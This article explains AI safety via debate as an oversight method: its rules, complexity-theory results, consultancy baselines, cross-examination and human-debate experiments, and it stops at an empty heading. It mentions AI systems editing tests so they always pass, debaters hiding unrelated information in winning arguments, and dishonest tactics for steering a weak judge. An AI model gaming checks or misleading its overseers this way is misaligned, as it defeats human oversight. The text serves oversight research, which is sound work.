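# Iterated debate: multi-round argument between AI systems as a method of oversight

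## Debate between two AI systems before a judge: rules and terms

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to check. Two AI systems, called debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which of them has won. The judge may be a human or a weaker AI model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method mainly as a way to train models, with the judge's verdict as the debaters' reward. A debate can have one exchange or many. In iterated debate, each exchange responds to the previous one, so the dispute can narrow from a large question to a small one.

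Developers need such a method because of how they train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces models that merely sound truthful. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give the example of a model that drafts contracts in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Misplaced commas in legal texts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but no developer can afford to have an expert read a whole contract for one training label.

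The difficulty remains when a machine replaces the human rater. Automatic tests work for some code, but Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that AI systems often learn to edit the tests so that they always pass, even in training environments that are only slightly misconfigured. If a second AI model acts as the rater, the model in training learns that rater's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found this on mathematics problems, where the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. The general problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how a weaker supervisor can accurately judge a stronger system.

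### The rules

In the game Irving and colleagues define, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge looks at the question, answers and statements and names a winner, following an instruction such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

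In practice the verdict can be split between the debaters. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge model for eight independent verdicts per debate. If six of the eight favour the first debater, it receives 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. The two rewards add up to one instead of zero, which does not change the incentives. Usually one model plays both sides, which is called self-play and keeps the debaters evenly matched.

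Under the original rules, neither debater has to lie, because the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters more often assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, to see whether the debater with the true answer wins. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer to keep running the debate at that stage, without a human, and to trust an answer as long as the opposing debater finds no flaw.

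Debaters can speak alternately or at the same time. With alternating turns, the second speaker has seen the first speaker's latest statement, which may be an advantage. Simultaneous turns remove this asymmetry, though Irving and colleagues expected them to make the game noisier or harder to learn. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used three simultaneous turns per debater of at most 100 words each, citing evidence that alternation can bias judges towards the second speaker. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns until the judge chose to stop. In all these formats, a round is one exchange in which each debater has a turn, and the transcript is everything the debaters have written.

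### A disputed pull request

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) illustrate how successive rounds work with an example from software engineering. An AI system has written a large pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program that someone must approve before they are added. A careful review would take a human expert a long time, so the debater that wrote the code defends it while a second debater reviews it for faults.

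In the first round, the coding debater submits the pull request, and the reviewing debater objects that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coding debater traces the function on that input step by step and argues that the value is right. The reviewing debater picks one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code the program relies on), and claims that the library function does not behave as the coding debater says. In the third round, the coding debater cites the library's documentation. The reviewing debater replies that the production environment, where the program will run, has a different version of the library from the one in the documentation. The judge can look up the version without having read or understood the pull request.

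The judge can decide who wins by looking up a version number, though there may be other faults in parts of the change that neither debater mentioned. The result is still evidence about thousands of lines of code because of the debaters' incentives. A reviewing debater that wants to win will raise the objection that is hardest to answer, so if that objection fails, the code is probably good. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where an amateur who could not evaluate a single move can still see from the score of one game which of two professionals is likely the stronger. The inference depends on the debaters' skill. A reviewing debater that overlooks the worst bug gives the judge unwarranted confidence in the code, and if the coding debater is too weak to defend correct code, the judge will reject it.

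On this account, debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones. Two conventions in the original proposal keep them on that line. A debater wins by refuting any one of its opponent's points, however many others the opponent has made. A debater that switches to a new position halfway through concedes, so the coding debater may not answer the objection about the library by submitting a different pull request.

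### Three things called multi-round debate

The experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues use free-text debate, in which the judge reads the transcript and weighs it as a whole. If the pull request dispute were held in this form, the judge would have three rounds of argument to weigh, with the version number as one consideration among several. The debaters may narrow the question if that helps them, but no rule requires it.

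In recursive debate, the rules require the narrowing. Much of the theory is about this form. One debater splits its claim into sub-claims, and the next round addresses only one of them. The splitting continues until a sub-claim is simple enough for the judge to decide directly. The judge rules only on that last sub-claim, and the protocol determines what the ruling means for the original claim. In the pull-request case, the debate would narrow from "the change is correct" to "this function is correct on this input", then to "this library call returns this value", and finally to a claim about the version.

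Many papers use the name "multi-agent debate" for a different procedure, a discussion among several models that ends in agreement or a vote. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds. In one example, two copies count the gems in a treasure chest and get 225 and 595. After reading each other's reasoning, both settle on the correct answer, 595. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) defines the procedure as an iterative search for consensus.

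Studies disagree on whether discussion between models improves on a simple vote. Du and colleagues found that it does, but Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found the opposite with newer models. Five copies of a small Qwen model averaged 76.9% accuracy over seven benchmarks by voting once, and 73.8% in the best arrangement with discussion. Whatever its accuracy, consensus-seeking discussion is a separate subject from debate as a method of oversight. The models pool their answers and do not compete for anyone's verdict, so there is no weaker judge to protect from being misled.

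### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Experimenters need a condition without an opposing debater to find out whether the opponent adds anything. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. A single model or person, the consultant, argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions. A coin toss decides whether the consultant is assigned the right answer or the wrong one. In the pull request example, one model would defend the code, which would have a fault half the time, and the judge would hear about the library version only if the judge thought to ask.

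Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a non-expert also faces a single unreliable expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a user who questions one model and then decides whether to accept its answer is also in the position of a consultancy judge. Consultancy is easy for debate to beat, because a coin toss decides whether the consultant argues for the right answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) calls it a weak baseline for this reason, since a real assistant may well be right more than half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a stricter version called double consultancy, in which the judge reads two consultants' cases for the two answers side by side. Debate adds refutation to this, because the two consultants never reply to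 each other.

### How the theory models the judge

Proofs about debate need a mathematical object to stand in for the human, usually a human-judgment oracle. This is a function that takes one small question and returns yes or no. The debaters and the judge can put questions to it but cannot look inside it. "Does the production system run the version that the documentation describes?" is a suitable question, but "Is this pull request good?" is too broad. In some models the oracle is random, so it may answer the same question differently on different occasions, as people do.

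Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) explain that in a real training run, a debater consults the oracle by predicting, from its own knowledge, what a human would say, which takes no human time. When the judge consults the oracle, a person has to answer. The number of questions the judge asks therefore determines how much human input training needs.

The word "query" has a second meaning in this literature. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count each bit of the transcript or the original input that the judge inspects as a query. Reading the part of the trace that contains the library call takes queries of this kind, while asking the human about the version is a query to the oracle. A protocol can use few queries of one kind and many of the other.

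The theoretical papers call the judge the verifier, and they describe its limits in the language of computational complexity, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The later proofs use three classes:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. Tracing a fast function on one given input is a task of this sort. The judge in the proofs can do this much and no more.
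- NP contains the problems where a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check, even if finding the proof is very hard. "Does this function fail on some input?" is an example, as long as a wrong value is easy to recognise: the search may be hopeless, but anyone who receives the bad input can run the function and see.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a modest amount of memory, again bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, but with no limit on time. Deciding who wins a game of Go with a cap on the number of turns is such a problem.

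Each class contains the one before it. Games belong in PSPACE because the statement "the first player can win" has the form ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). In words, there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, until a quick check H of the whole sequence favours the first player. A debate about a question q has the same form, where the moves are the debaters' statements and the judge performs the check H. Irving and colleagues used this to show that ideal debaters would let a judge limited to P decide any question in PSPACE.

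### What a protocol should guarantee

Theorists want a debate protocol to be complete and sound. Both properties concern the honest debater, which argues for the correct answer and follows the protocol. A protocol is complete if an honest debater defending a true claim wins. If the pull request is correct, for example, its author can answer any objection by tracing the code truthfully. A protocol is sound if a debater defending a false claim loses to an honest opponent. If the function fails because production has the wrong version of the library, an honest reviewing debater wins however the author defends the code. Safety depends mainly on soundness, because a failure of soundness lets bad code through, whereas a failure of completeness means the developer loses good code.

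When the oracle is random, the judge's verdict can't be certain to be right, so completeness and soundness are defined with probabilities. A protocol has completeness c if the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least c, whatever the opposing debater does. It has soundness s if the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most s, whatever its defender does. The definitions require c > ½ > s. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s. If c is 2/3, the majority verdict of three independent debates on a true claim is right with probability at least 20/27, or about 74%, and more debates raise this figure.

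Both guarantees cover only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater with several winning arguments can choose among them to pass on information unrelated to the question, and still win.

Guarantees also differ in what they assume about the opponent. A dominant strategy is best whatever the other side does. For example, a reviewing debater that can check every step of a trace and always challenges the first false one will defeat every dishonest trace, without knowing in advance what sort of coder it faces. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a stable outcome of a game in which one player commits first and the other replies with its best response. The coding debater might settle on hiding faults in library calls, for instance, and the reviewing debater would then learn to look there. Each dishonest coder loses to some reviewer, but different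 coders may require different reviewers. Li and colleagues consider this a much weaker condition and argue that training towards dominant strategies is more stable and more tractable in practice.

### The hope behind debate

Irving and colleagues rest their whole proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Successive rounds of debate are supposed to make this true. Suppose the function does fail in production. To keep defending it, the coding debater must misreport a step of the trace, then misdescribe the library, then give a false version number. Each statement is narrower and easier to check than the last, and the reviewing debater has to catch only one false statement. A debater that wrote correct code has an easier task because the true answer to every narrower question supports its case.

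The rules don't guarantee that the claim is true, and the researchers who proposed it treat it as an empirical question. The judge has to be able to answer the final question correctly, but people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. The honest debater also has to be able to find the false step, and it may fail even when it knows that there is one. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of the debate, the rounds are not settling anything, and Irving and colleagues note that experimenters can measure this. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that, even with a perfect judge, a proof that the honest debater has a winning strategy does not show that training will find it.

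## What an extra round adds in theory

Each further statement in a debate lets the same judge settle a harder class of questions, as long as the debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues showed this for a judge limited to polynomial time (P) and debaters with unlimited computing power, by working out which questions the judge can settle after no statements, one statement, two, and so on.

With no statements, the judge has to find the answer alone, so it can settle only problems in P. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, where a model learns from answers that people can produce themselves. With one statement, a debater supplies a solution and the judge checks it, so the judge can settle problems in NP. Ordinary reinforcement learning corresponds to this level, since the person giving the reward only has to recognise a good solution, not find one.

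A second statement, from the opposing debater, lets the judge settle more questions, such as "Is there a function of at most 50 lines that returns the right value on every input?" One debater writes the function, the other looks for an input on which it fails, and the judge runs the function on that input. The questions that can be settled with two statements form the class Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with P at the bottom and NP on the first level. A debate with a fixed number n of statements reaches level n, so each full round of two statements adds two levels. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE.

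Most complexity theorists believe that every level is larger than the one below, but nobody has proved this, even for the step from P to NP. If two neighbouring levels were equal, adding any fixed number of statements beyond that point would gain nothing.

The number of statements a question needs also depends on what the judge can do. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters arguing about the best holiday destination. If the judge can correctly rank any two places, two statements are enough, because the second debater can beat any answer except the best one. Otherwise, the judge needs to hear more. Suppose one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the third statement would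 have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debate to end when one debater resigns because it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure.

### The winning condition on a small board

The formula behind these results is easiest to read on a tiny game. A token starts on square 0 of a track. Two players take turns moving it forward by one or two squares, and whoever lands it exactly on the last square wins. If the last square is number 4, the first player can force a win with the third move:

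∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ : x₀ + x₁ + x₂ = 4

In words, this means that there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a third move that brings the token to square 4. This is true because the first player can move one square, then move two if the opponent moved one, or one if the opponent moved two.

On a track that ends at square 3, the second player wins instead, because for every first move there is a reply that reaches the end. Negating such a statement swaps "there is" and "for every". So in any game that must end and has no draws, if the first player cannot force a win, the second player can. A player in a winning position always has a move that keeps it winning, whatever the opponent does.

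The judge of a debate has to check only the debate that took place, not every debate that could have. Similarly, if two players take turns moving one or two squares along a 40-square track, there are about 166 million possible games, but anyone can check who won by adding up the moves of the game they played. "AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018) proves that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, over polynomially many statements, produces the right answer. The proof is short because a textbook result already turns every PSPACE problem into a formula with alternating quantifiers, and the debaters take turns choosing values for its variables.

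PSPACE is also the upper limit for debates in which both sides see everything. A computer can find out who wins such a debate by exploring one line of play at a time and erasing it before starting the next. This may take exponential time, but it needs only enough memory for one line.

### Halving a computation of 1,024 steps

Suppose debater A claims that a program, run for 1,024 steps from a known starting point, ends with the answer "yes". Debater B disputes this, and the judge has time to check only one step. A first states the final configuration, meaning the full contents of the program's memory and the next instruction. In each round, A states the configuration halfway through the disputed stretch, and B picks the half it disputes. The disputed stretch is 512 steps long after one round, 256 after two, and one after ten.

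Say the true answer is "no", and A has invented a record of the computation that is correct up to step 700 and false from step 701 onwards. B compares each midpoint with the true configuration, then disputes the first half if the midpoint is false and the second half if it is true.

| Round | Disputed stretch | Midpoint A states | True or false | Half B picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,024 | 512 | true | 512–1,024 |
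| 2 | 512–1,024 | 768 | false | 512–768 |
| 3 | 512–768 | 640 | true | 640–768 |
| 4 | 640–768 | 704 | false | 640–704 |
| 5 | 640–704 | 672 | true | 672–704 |
| 6 | 672–704 | 688 | true | 688–704 |
| 7 | 688–704 | 696 | true | 696–704 |
| 8 | 696–704 | 700 | true | 700–704 |
| 9 | 700–704 | 702 | false | 700–702 |
| 10 | 700–702 | 701 | false | 700–701 |

The judge runs the program for one step from A's configuration after step 700 and gets a different configuration from the one A stated for step 701, so B wins.

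B's rule works however A lies, even if A makes up each midpoint as the debate goes on. The disputed stretch begins with a true configuration, the known starting point, and ends with a false one. Whatever midpoint A states, B can pick a half that also begins true and ends false. After ten rounds that half is a single step, which must be wrong because a correct step cannot lead from a true configuration to a false one. If the answer is "yes", A wins by stating the true midpoint every time, because either half B picks is then correct.

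Each extra round doubles the length of computation that the judge can rule on. Twenty rounds cover more than a million steps and forty rounds cover more than a trillion, while the judge still checks only one step. The judge does not have to read most of the transcript, a point that Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) formalize as a theorem. Memory limits the method, because A must be able to write out a whole configuration. This is why debate reaches PSPACE, which limits memory but not time.

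The same method settles disputes about totals. There are six prime numbers below 16. Suppose A claims there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The judge checks that four and three make seven, and B disputes the upper half, which really contains only 11 and 13. A now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and B disputes the second group. A claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and B disputes 14–15. A has to say which of the two is prime and chooses 15, and the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5. Four rounds are enough for 16 numbers, and n rounds for 2ⁿ. Irving and colleagues note as a drawback that even simple statistical questions need this many rounds. A dispute about the average of a million records would take about twenty.

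### Older results on games and computation

The relevant mathematics comes from *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981), which introduced the alternating Turing machine, a variant of the standard mathematical model of a computer. At some points the machine splits into several continuations and accepts if at least one of them accepts, while at others it accepts only if all of them do. These two kinds of branching match the two debaters' turns, because A needs only one good move while B may choose any reply. Chandra and colleagues proved that these machines can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE in polynomial time, and that limiting how often they switch between the two kinds of branching gives the levels of the polynomial hierarchy.

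Their proof adapts the halving idea from earlier work by Savitch. The machine guesses a middle configuration, then branches to check both halves, and repeats this on each half. A program with S units of memory has at most cˢ configurations, for some constant c, so the number of halvings is proportional to S. Writing out a configuration also takes time proportional to S, so the total time is proportional to S². In a debate, A supplies the guess, and B chooses one half to check instead of both.

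Twenty years before the AI debate proposal, Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, described alternation as two players of unlimited computing power who "argue" before a polynomial-time referee. The survey also reports that if one player makes random moves, the game still covers exactly PSPACE, even when the referee has to be right with probability at least 2/3. In theory, then, one debater facing random challenges is as useful to the judge as two debaters. However, the proof depends on translating the question into algebra, and a dispute about a contract or a pull request has no obvious algebraic translation.

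*Making Games Short* (Feige and Kilian, 1997) studies how few rounds are enough when the judge exchanges private messages with each player that the other player cannot see. As *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) summarises the result, one private round covers exactly PSPACE, and polynomially many cover EXP, the problems an algorithm can solve in exponential time. As far as anyone knows, a debate in which both players see every message needs many rounds to reach PSPACE, so private messages can replace extra rounds. Cross-examination, in which the judge questions a copy of a debater that cannot see the rest of the debate, uses secrecy in a similar way.

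The one-round protocol of Kol and Raz uses secrecy to expose false claims. The judge asks one player for a polynomial describing the values in a computation along a whole curve of points. It asks the other player for the value at a single point on that curve, and the first player does not know which point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false polynomial will almost certainly conflict with the honest player's answer.

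With more rounds, the messages can be shorter. If the longest chain of dependent steps in the computation has length d, a protocol with r rounds needs communication of about d^(1/r), times a factor that grows slowly with the size of the computation. For a chain of a million steps, d^(1/r) is a million with one round, a thousand with two and a hundred with three. It was less clear how additional private rounds affect the range of problems a protocol can decide. Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, wrote that the class of problems decidable with a fixed number of turns greater than one might be PSPACE, EXP or something in between.

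### When the assumptions fail

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem holds for optimal play. They could approximate this with a search algorithm in a small image experiment, but no practical system will achieve it on hard questions. In the halving protocol, a single mistake can lose the debate. If B disputes a half that is entirely correct, A can win by telling the truth from then on. Suppose B picks the right half 95% of the time, independently in each round, and loses after any mistake. B then wins about 60% of ten-round debates but only 13% of forty-round ones. Extra rounds let the judge rule on more questions, but they also give the honest debater more chances to make a mistake. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to optimal play will miss some arguments without trying to mislead, but they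 call this hope "far from a solid argument".

Unlimited computing power is an equally strong assumption. To state the true configuration at step 512, A must first run the program to that step. This is easy for a program of 1,024 steps but impossible for one of 2¹⁰⁰, even though the judge would need only a hundred rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) criticise the original framework for this reason and design protocols in which the honest side still has the higher expected reward when its running time is limited.

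The halving protocol also requires a computation without randomness. If a program simulates 1,024 coin tosses, a dishonest A can report heads every time. B can narrow the dispute to any single toss, but the judge will find nothing wrong with it, even though the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴. Fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question repairs the theorem. Irving and colleagues doubt that real debaters could learn to play the repaired version, especially where small changes in the random numbers have large effects.

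The judge's ruling on the last step decides the debate, and a dishonest debater can influence which step that is. A judge might rule correctly on 1,023 of the 1,024 steps and wrongly accept one particular false step. If that false step leads to a "yes", A can put the lie there and keep the rest of the record consistent. B then has nothing else to dispute, so the debate ends at the one step the judge gets wrong. A judge who is right on 99.9% of the steps can therefore decide every such debate wrongly. The result depends on the judge's accuracy on the worst question a debater can steer towards, and adding rounds does not improve that accuracy.

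### Questions that may not break into checkable parts

The theorem also requires the question to divide into parts small enough for the judge to check, as programs and sums do. Irving and colleagues are less sure about judgments that combine several lines of evidence. One debater can summarise the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary, which works when the parts combine in a way as simple as addition. The researchers don't know whether this method works in general, or whether people can debate concepts that they use well but cannot define.

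*The limits of AI safety via debate*, an essay on the conditions under which debate would fail, argues that a concept may divide into checkable parts in principle and still take too long to explain. In its thought experiment, someone travels back to 1800 and has to convince a judge living then of the statement "Today I played Fortnite", a video game. The judge has never heard of electricity, computers or the internet, and each would need a long explanation. Other questions, such as how much of human character comes from genes and how much from upbringing, might need experiments that last generations.

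Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the judge does not have to follow every branch, because a debate takes only one path through the tree of arguments. If a claim depends on two others, the opponent has to choose which one to attack and cannot come back to the other. The person from 1800 does not need to understand electricity fully, only to see the opponent fail to find a flaw in the claim that it exists. If every claim splits in two at each of forty levels, there are about a trillion claims at the bottom, and the judge looks at one of them.

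The essay's author accepted most of this reply. Irving and colleagues give an example that supports it. A judge with no training in advanced mathematics has to rule on a proof thousands of pages long, and one debater claims that a certain lemma is the first mistake. The dispute narrows to an inference about "functors" and "adjoints". The judge doesn't know these words but can see that the conclusion follows from the premises, which both debaters accept. Because the debater said the lemma was the *first* mistake, it can't then object to an earlier line. Irving and colleagues still expect the example to leave readers uneasy, since a step could look logical but contain a flaw that the other debater misses.

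Shah's reply deals with the number of branches, but the path may still be too long, and the judge must still be able to check its last claim. The essay illustrates the problem of length with two debaters who both know that current physics is wrong. The dishonest one argues within the familiar theory and wins if the judge stops early. Shah answered that the honest debater can start by pointing out inconsistencies in the old theory and introduce the new one gradually, which helps only if the debate has enough rounds. The last claim is the harder problem for the question about genes and upbringing. If it concerns the result of an experiment that nobody has run, more rounds cannot supply the result. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

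One proposal for questions too deep for the available rounds is to let a debater win by arguing that the question cannot be settled in time. Suppose the debaters disagree about who wins a long game, and the debate is limited to 100 moves. One debater claims that 100 moves are too few and plays to delay the end, while the other tries to win quickly. If the game is still going after 100 moves, the first debater wins the debate. The judge has to require this demonstration, because a debater that could win just by claiming that a question cannot be settled would do so on every question.

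## Narrowing the dispute: sub-claims and cross-examination

In the proofs, debaters narrow a dispute because narrowing helps the honest one win. In 2019 a team at OpenAI studied whether this also happens in ordinary language, using human experts in place of AI debaters. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reports that free argument often failed to narrow the dispute, and describes the rules the team added in response. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) continues the account to the end of 2020.

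### Physics puzzles and lay judges

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice already displaces its own weight of water. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge knew less physics than either debater, to imitate the gap between a human supervisor and a stronger AI system.

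At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. Workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts. The researchers planned to compare these judges with people who had read nothing and with people who had read a single explanation that might be right or wrong, but the workers rushed. More careful judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, did not reliably find the right answer either.

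The team then stopped looking for small statistical differences and aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. In theory honesty has a systematic advantage, so the researchers wanted a format that made this advantage obvious. They mostly tested new rules on themselves, because each version still had failures that were easy to find.

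### Evasion in free-text debate

The dishonest debaters often won by refusing to be specific. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "varying density" meant and asked a new question. Other dishonest debaters ignored requests to discuss one part of their argument, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. In many debates, each side ended up repeating its most persuasive point.

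A more attentive judge would not solve this. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes gave the example of someone listening to two physicists discuss a problem the listener doesn't understand. Each physicist says the other's argument has a flaw. Even a listener who follows every sentence can't tell from the exchange which flaw to look into. The physicists do know, so Barnes wanted rules that would use their knowledge.

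Dishonest debaters also gained from setting the terms of the discussion, because they could divide the problem in the wrong way and then reach the wrong answer while making only true statements within that division. An honest debater who could only attack this argument did worse than one who had also presented their own case. The new format therefore had both debaters argue for their own answers at the same time and then object to each other's arguments.

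### Rules that force the dispute to narrow

To stop the evasion, the researchers made the debaters state explicit sub-claims. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters. Each can then object, also in at most 250 characters, to a particular claim or to the way the claims fit together. The other debater must concede or challenge each objection. A challenged objection can become the subject of the next round, where one side defends the claim and the other defends the objection. That round covers only this dispute, so a debater can no longer change the subject.

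Someone has to choose which objection to pursue, and Barnes told Filan that a judge would only be guessing. The early 2020 rules let the dishonest debater choose, as a deliberately harsh test. The researchers also considered picking at random between the two debaters' preferences, but then the dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever its preference was picked, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand.

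Their solution was to have both debaters say, after each round, whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If only one is willing, it chooses. If both are, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and each choice deducts 0.02. An honest debater that chooses ten times and exposes the mistake still finishes with 0.8. A dishonest debater facing a correct argument has no mistake to find, so it loses points with each choice and never earns them back.

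The winner of the last round wins the whole debate. Without this rule, a dishonest debater could lose the narrow point and still win on the general impression it had made. But the rule caused two further problems:

- **Misleading implications.** Every sub-claim may be true while the conclusion does not follow, so a round about any one of them favours the dishonest side. Barnes and Christiano added a standing question to each round: given these sub-claims, which answer is better? The honest debater can make this the next topic.
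- **Overconfidence.** Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. In 98 cases out of 100 the statement is true, and the dishonest answer looks better. The researchers therefore replaced wins with a score that punishes confident mistakes heavily enough to make the true probability the best one to state.

### An iceberg with two meanings

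Splitting arguments into short claims made another problem worse. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a tub, the dishonest debater argued in two steps. Once the air has escaped, the iceberg floats deeper and "its displacement increases". Therefore "the water spills over". "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. Neither meaning makes the whole argument work:

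| Meaning of "the iceberg" | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | True | Does not follow |
| The ice and the air | False | Would follow |

If the honest debater attacks the first step, the dishonest one says it meant only the ice, but if the attack is on the second step, the dishonest one says it meant the ice and the air. Because the next round covers only one step, the judge may never see the two meanings side by side. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Barnes and colleagues could not make ambiguous debaters lose automatically, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters is sometimes ambiguous too.

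Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was infeasible because an opponent can take the argument in too many directions. Cross-examination has the same effect without the list.

### How cross-examination works

Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy a question of up to 200 characters, and the copy answers within the same limit. The copy's context includes everything up to the statement but nothing after it, so it can't tell which part of the argument the opponent is now attacking. The opponent can then quote the question and answer to the judge.

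In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy of the other debater whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. The copy does not know which answer will help. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the second step, and if it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the first. The copy might answer at random to avoid committing itself, so the rules let the questioner put the same question to about ten copies that cannot communicate with each other and quote whichever answer it likes. If the answers conflict with each other or with what the debater says later, the judge sees the contradiction.

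The debater has therefore committed itself to the meaning it would have given if asked immediately after making the statement, even though it never wrote that meaning down. The honest debater can also plan around this, because both debaters are copies of one model and can predict each other's answers.

Language models make cross-examination easy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out that it is enough to delete the debate's previous messages from the model's context and then question it. In their version, the judge can question copies too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper on safety methods for advanced AI, describes the technique as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate and asking it whether a proposition is true or false.

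Human debaters are harder to copy than AI systems, so cross-examining them required a substitute. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could return to the earlier round and continue from there, which required good faith on both sides. Another version used teams of two. If a debater seemed to have changed a meaning, a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds answered the same question. A member of the other team then tried to tell the two answers apart, and a correct guess won the debate. One reader of the proposal pointed out that a team that is losing should always try this, since a blind guess succeeds half the time.

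Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in several practice debates, but they did not measure its effect on accuracy. They also suspected that the game has no stable outcome, in which case training might never settle down. A dishonest debater needs its copies to agree with one another while remaining unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move, but cannot agree on one in secret because the other team can work out whatever they choose.

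### A dispute about prime numbers

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the early 2020 debate format with a three-round dispute over the number of primes up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater claims there are nine.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are nine primes up to 20 | There are eight |
| 2 | There are five primes up to 10 | There are four |
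| 3 | There are two primes between 5 and 10 | There is only one |

In the first round, the dishonest debater supports its total by counting five primes up to 10. That leaves four above 10, which is correct (11, 13, 17 and 19), so the honest debater objects to the count up to 10. The dishonest debater challenges the objection, which becomes the subject of the second round.

The dishonest debater now splits its claimed total of five primes into three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The first count is right, since 2, 3 and 5 are prime. The second count depends on whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only prime is 7.

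Before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent to define "between 5 and 10" with the signs <, > and =. The copy says it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Under this definition, the two ranges fit together but the second count is wrong, so the honest debater objects to that count. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted the count and objected that the two sub-claims do not add up to five.

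In the third round, the honest debater quotes the copy's answer. No objections remain, so the judge decides whether there are one or two primes among 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The judge does not have to count the primes up to 20 or notice that "between" had two meanings.

### Why cross-examination extends the reach to NEXP

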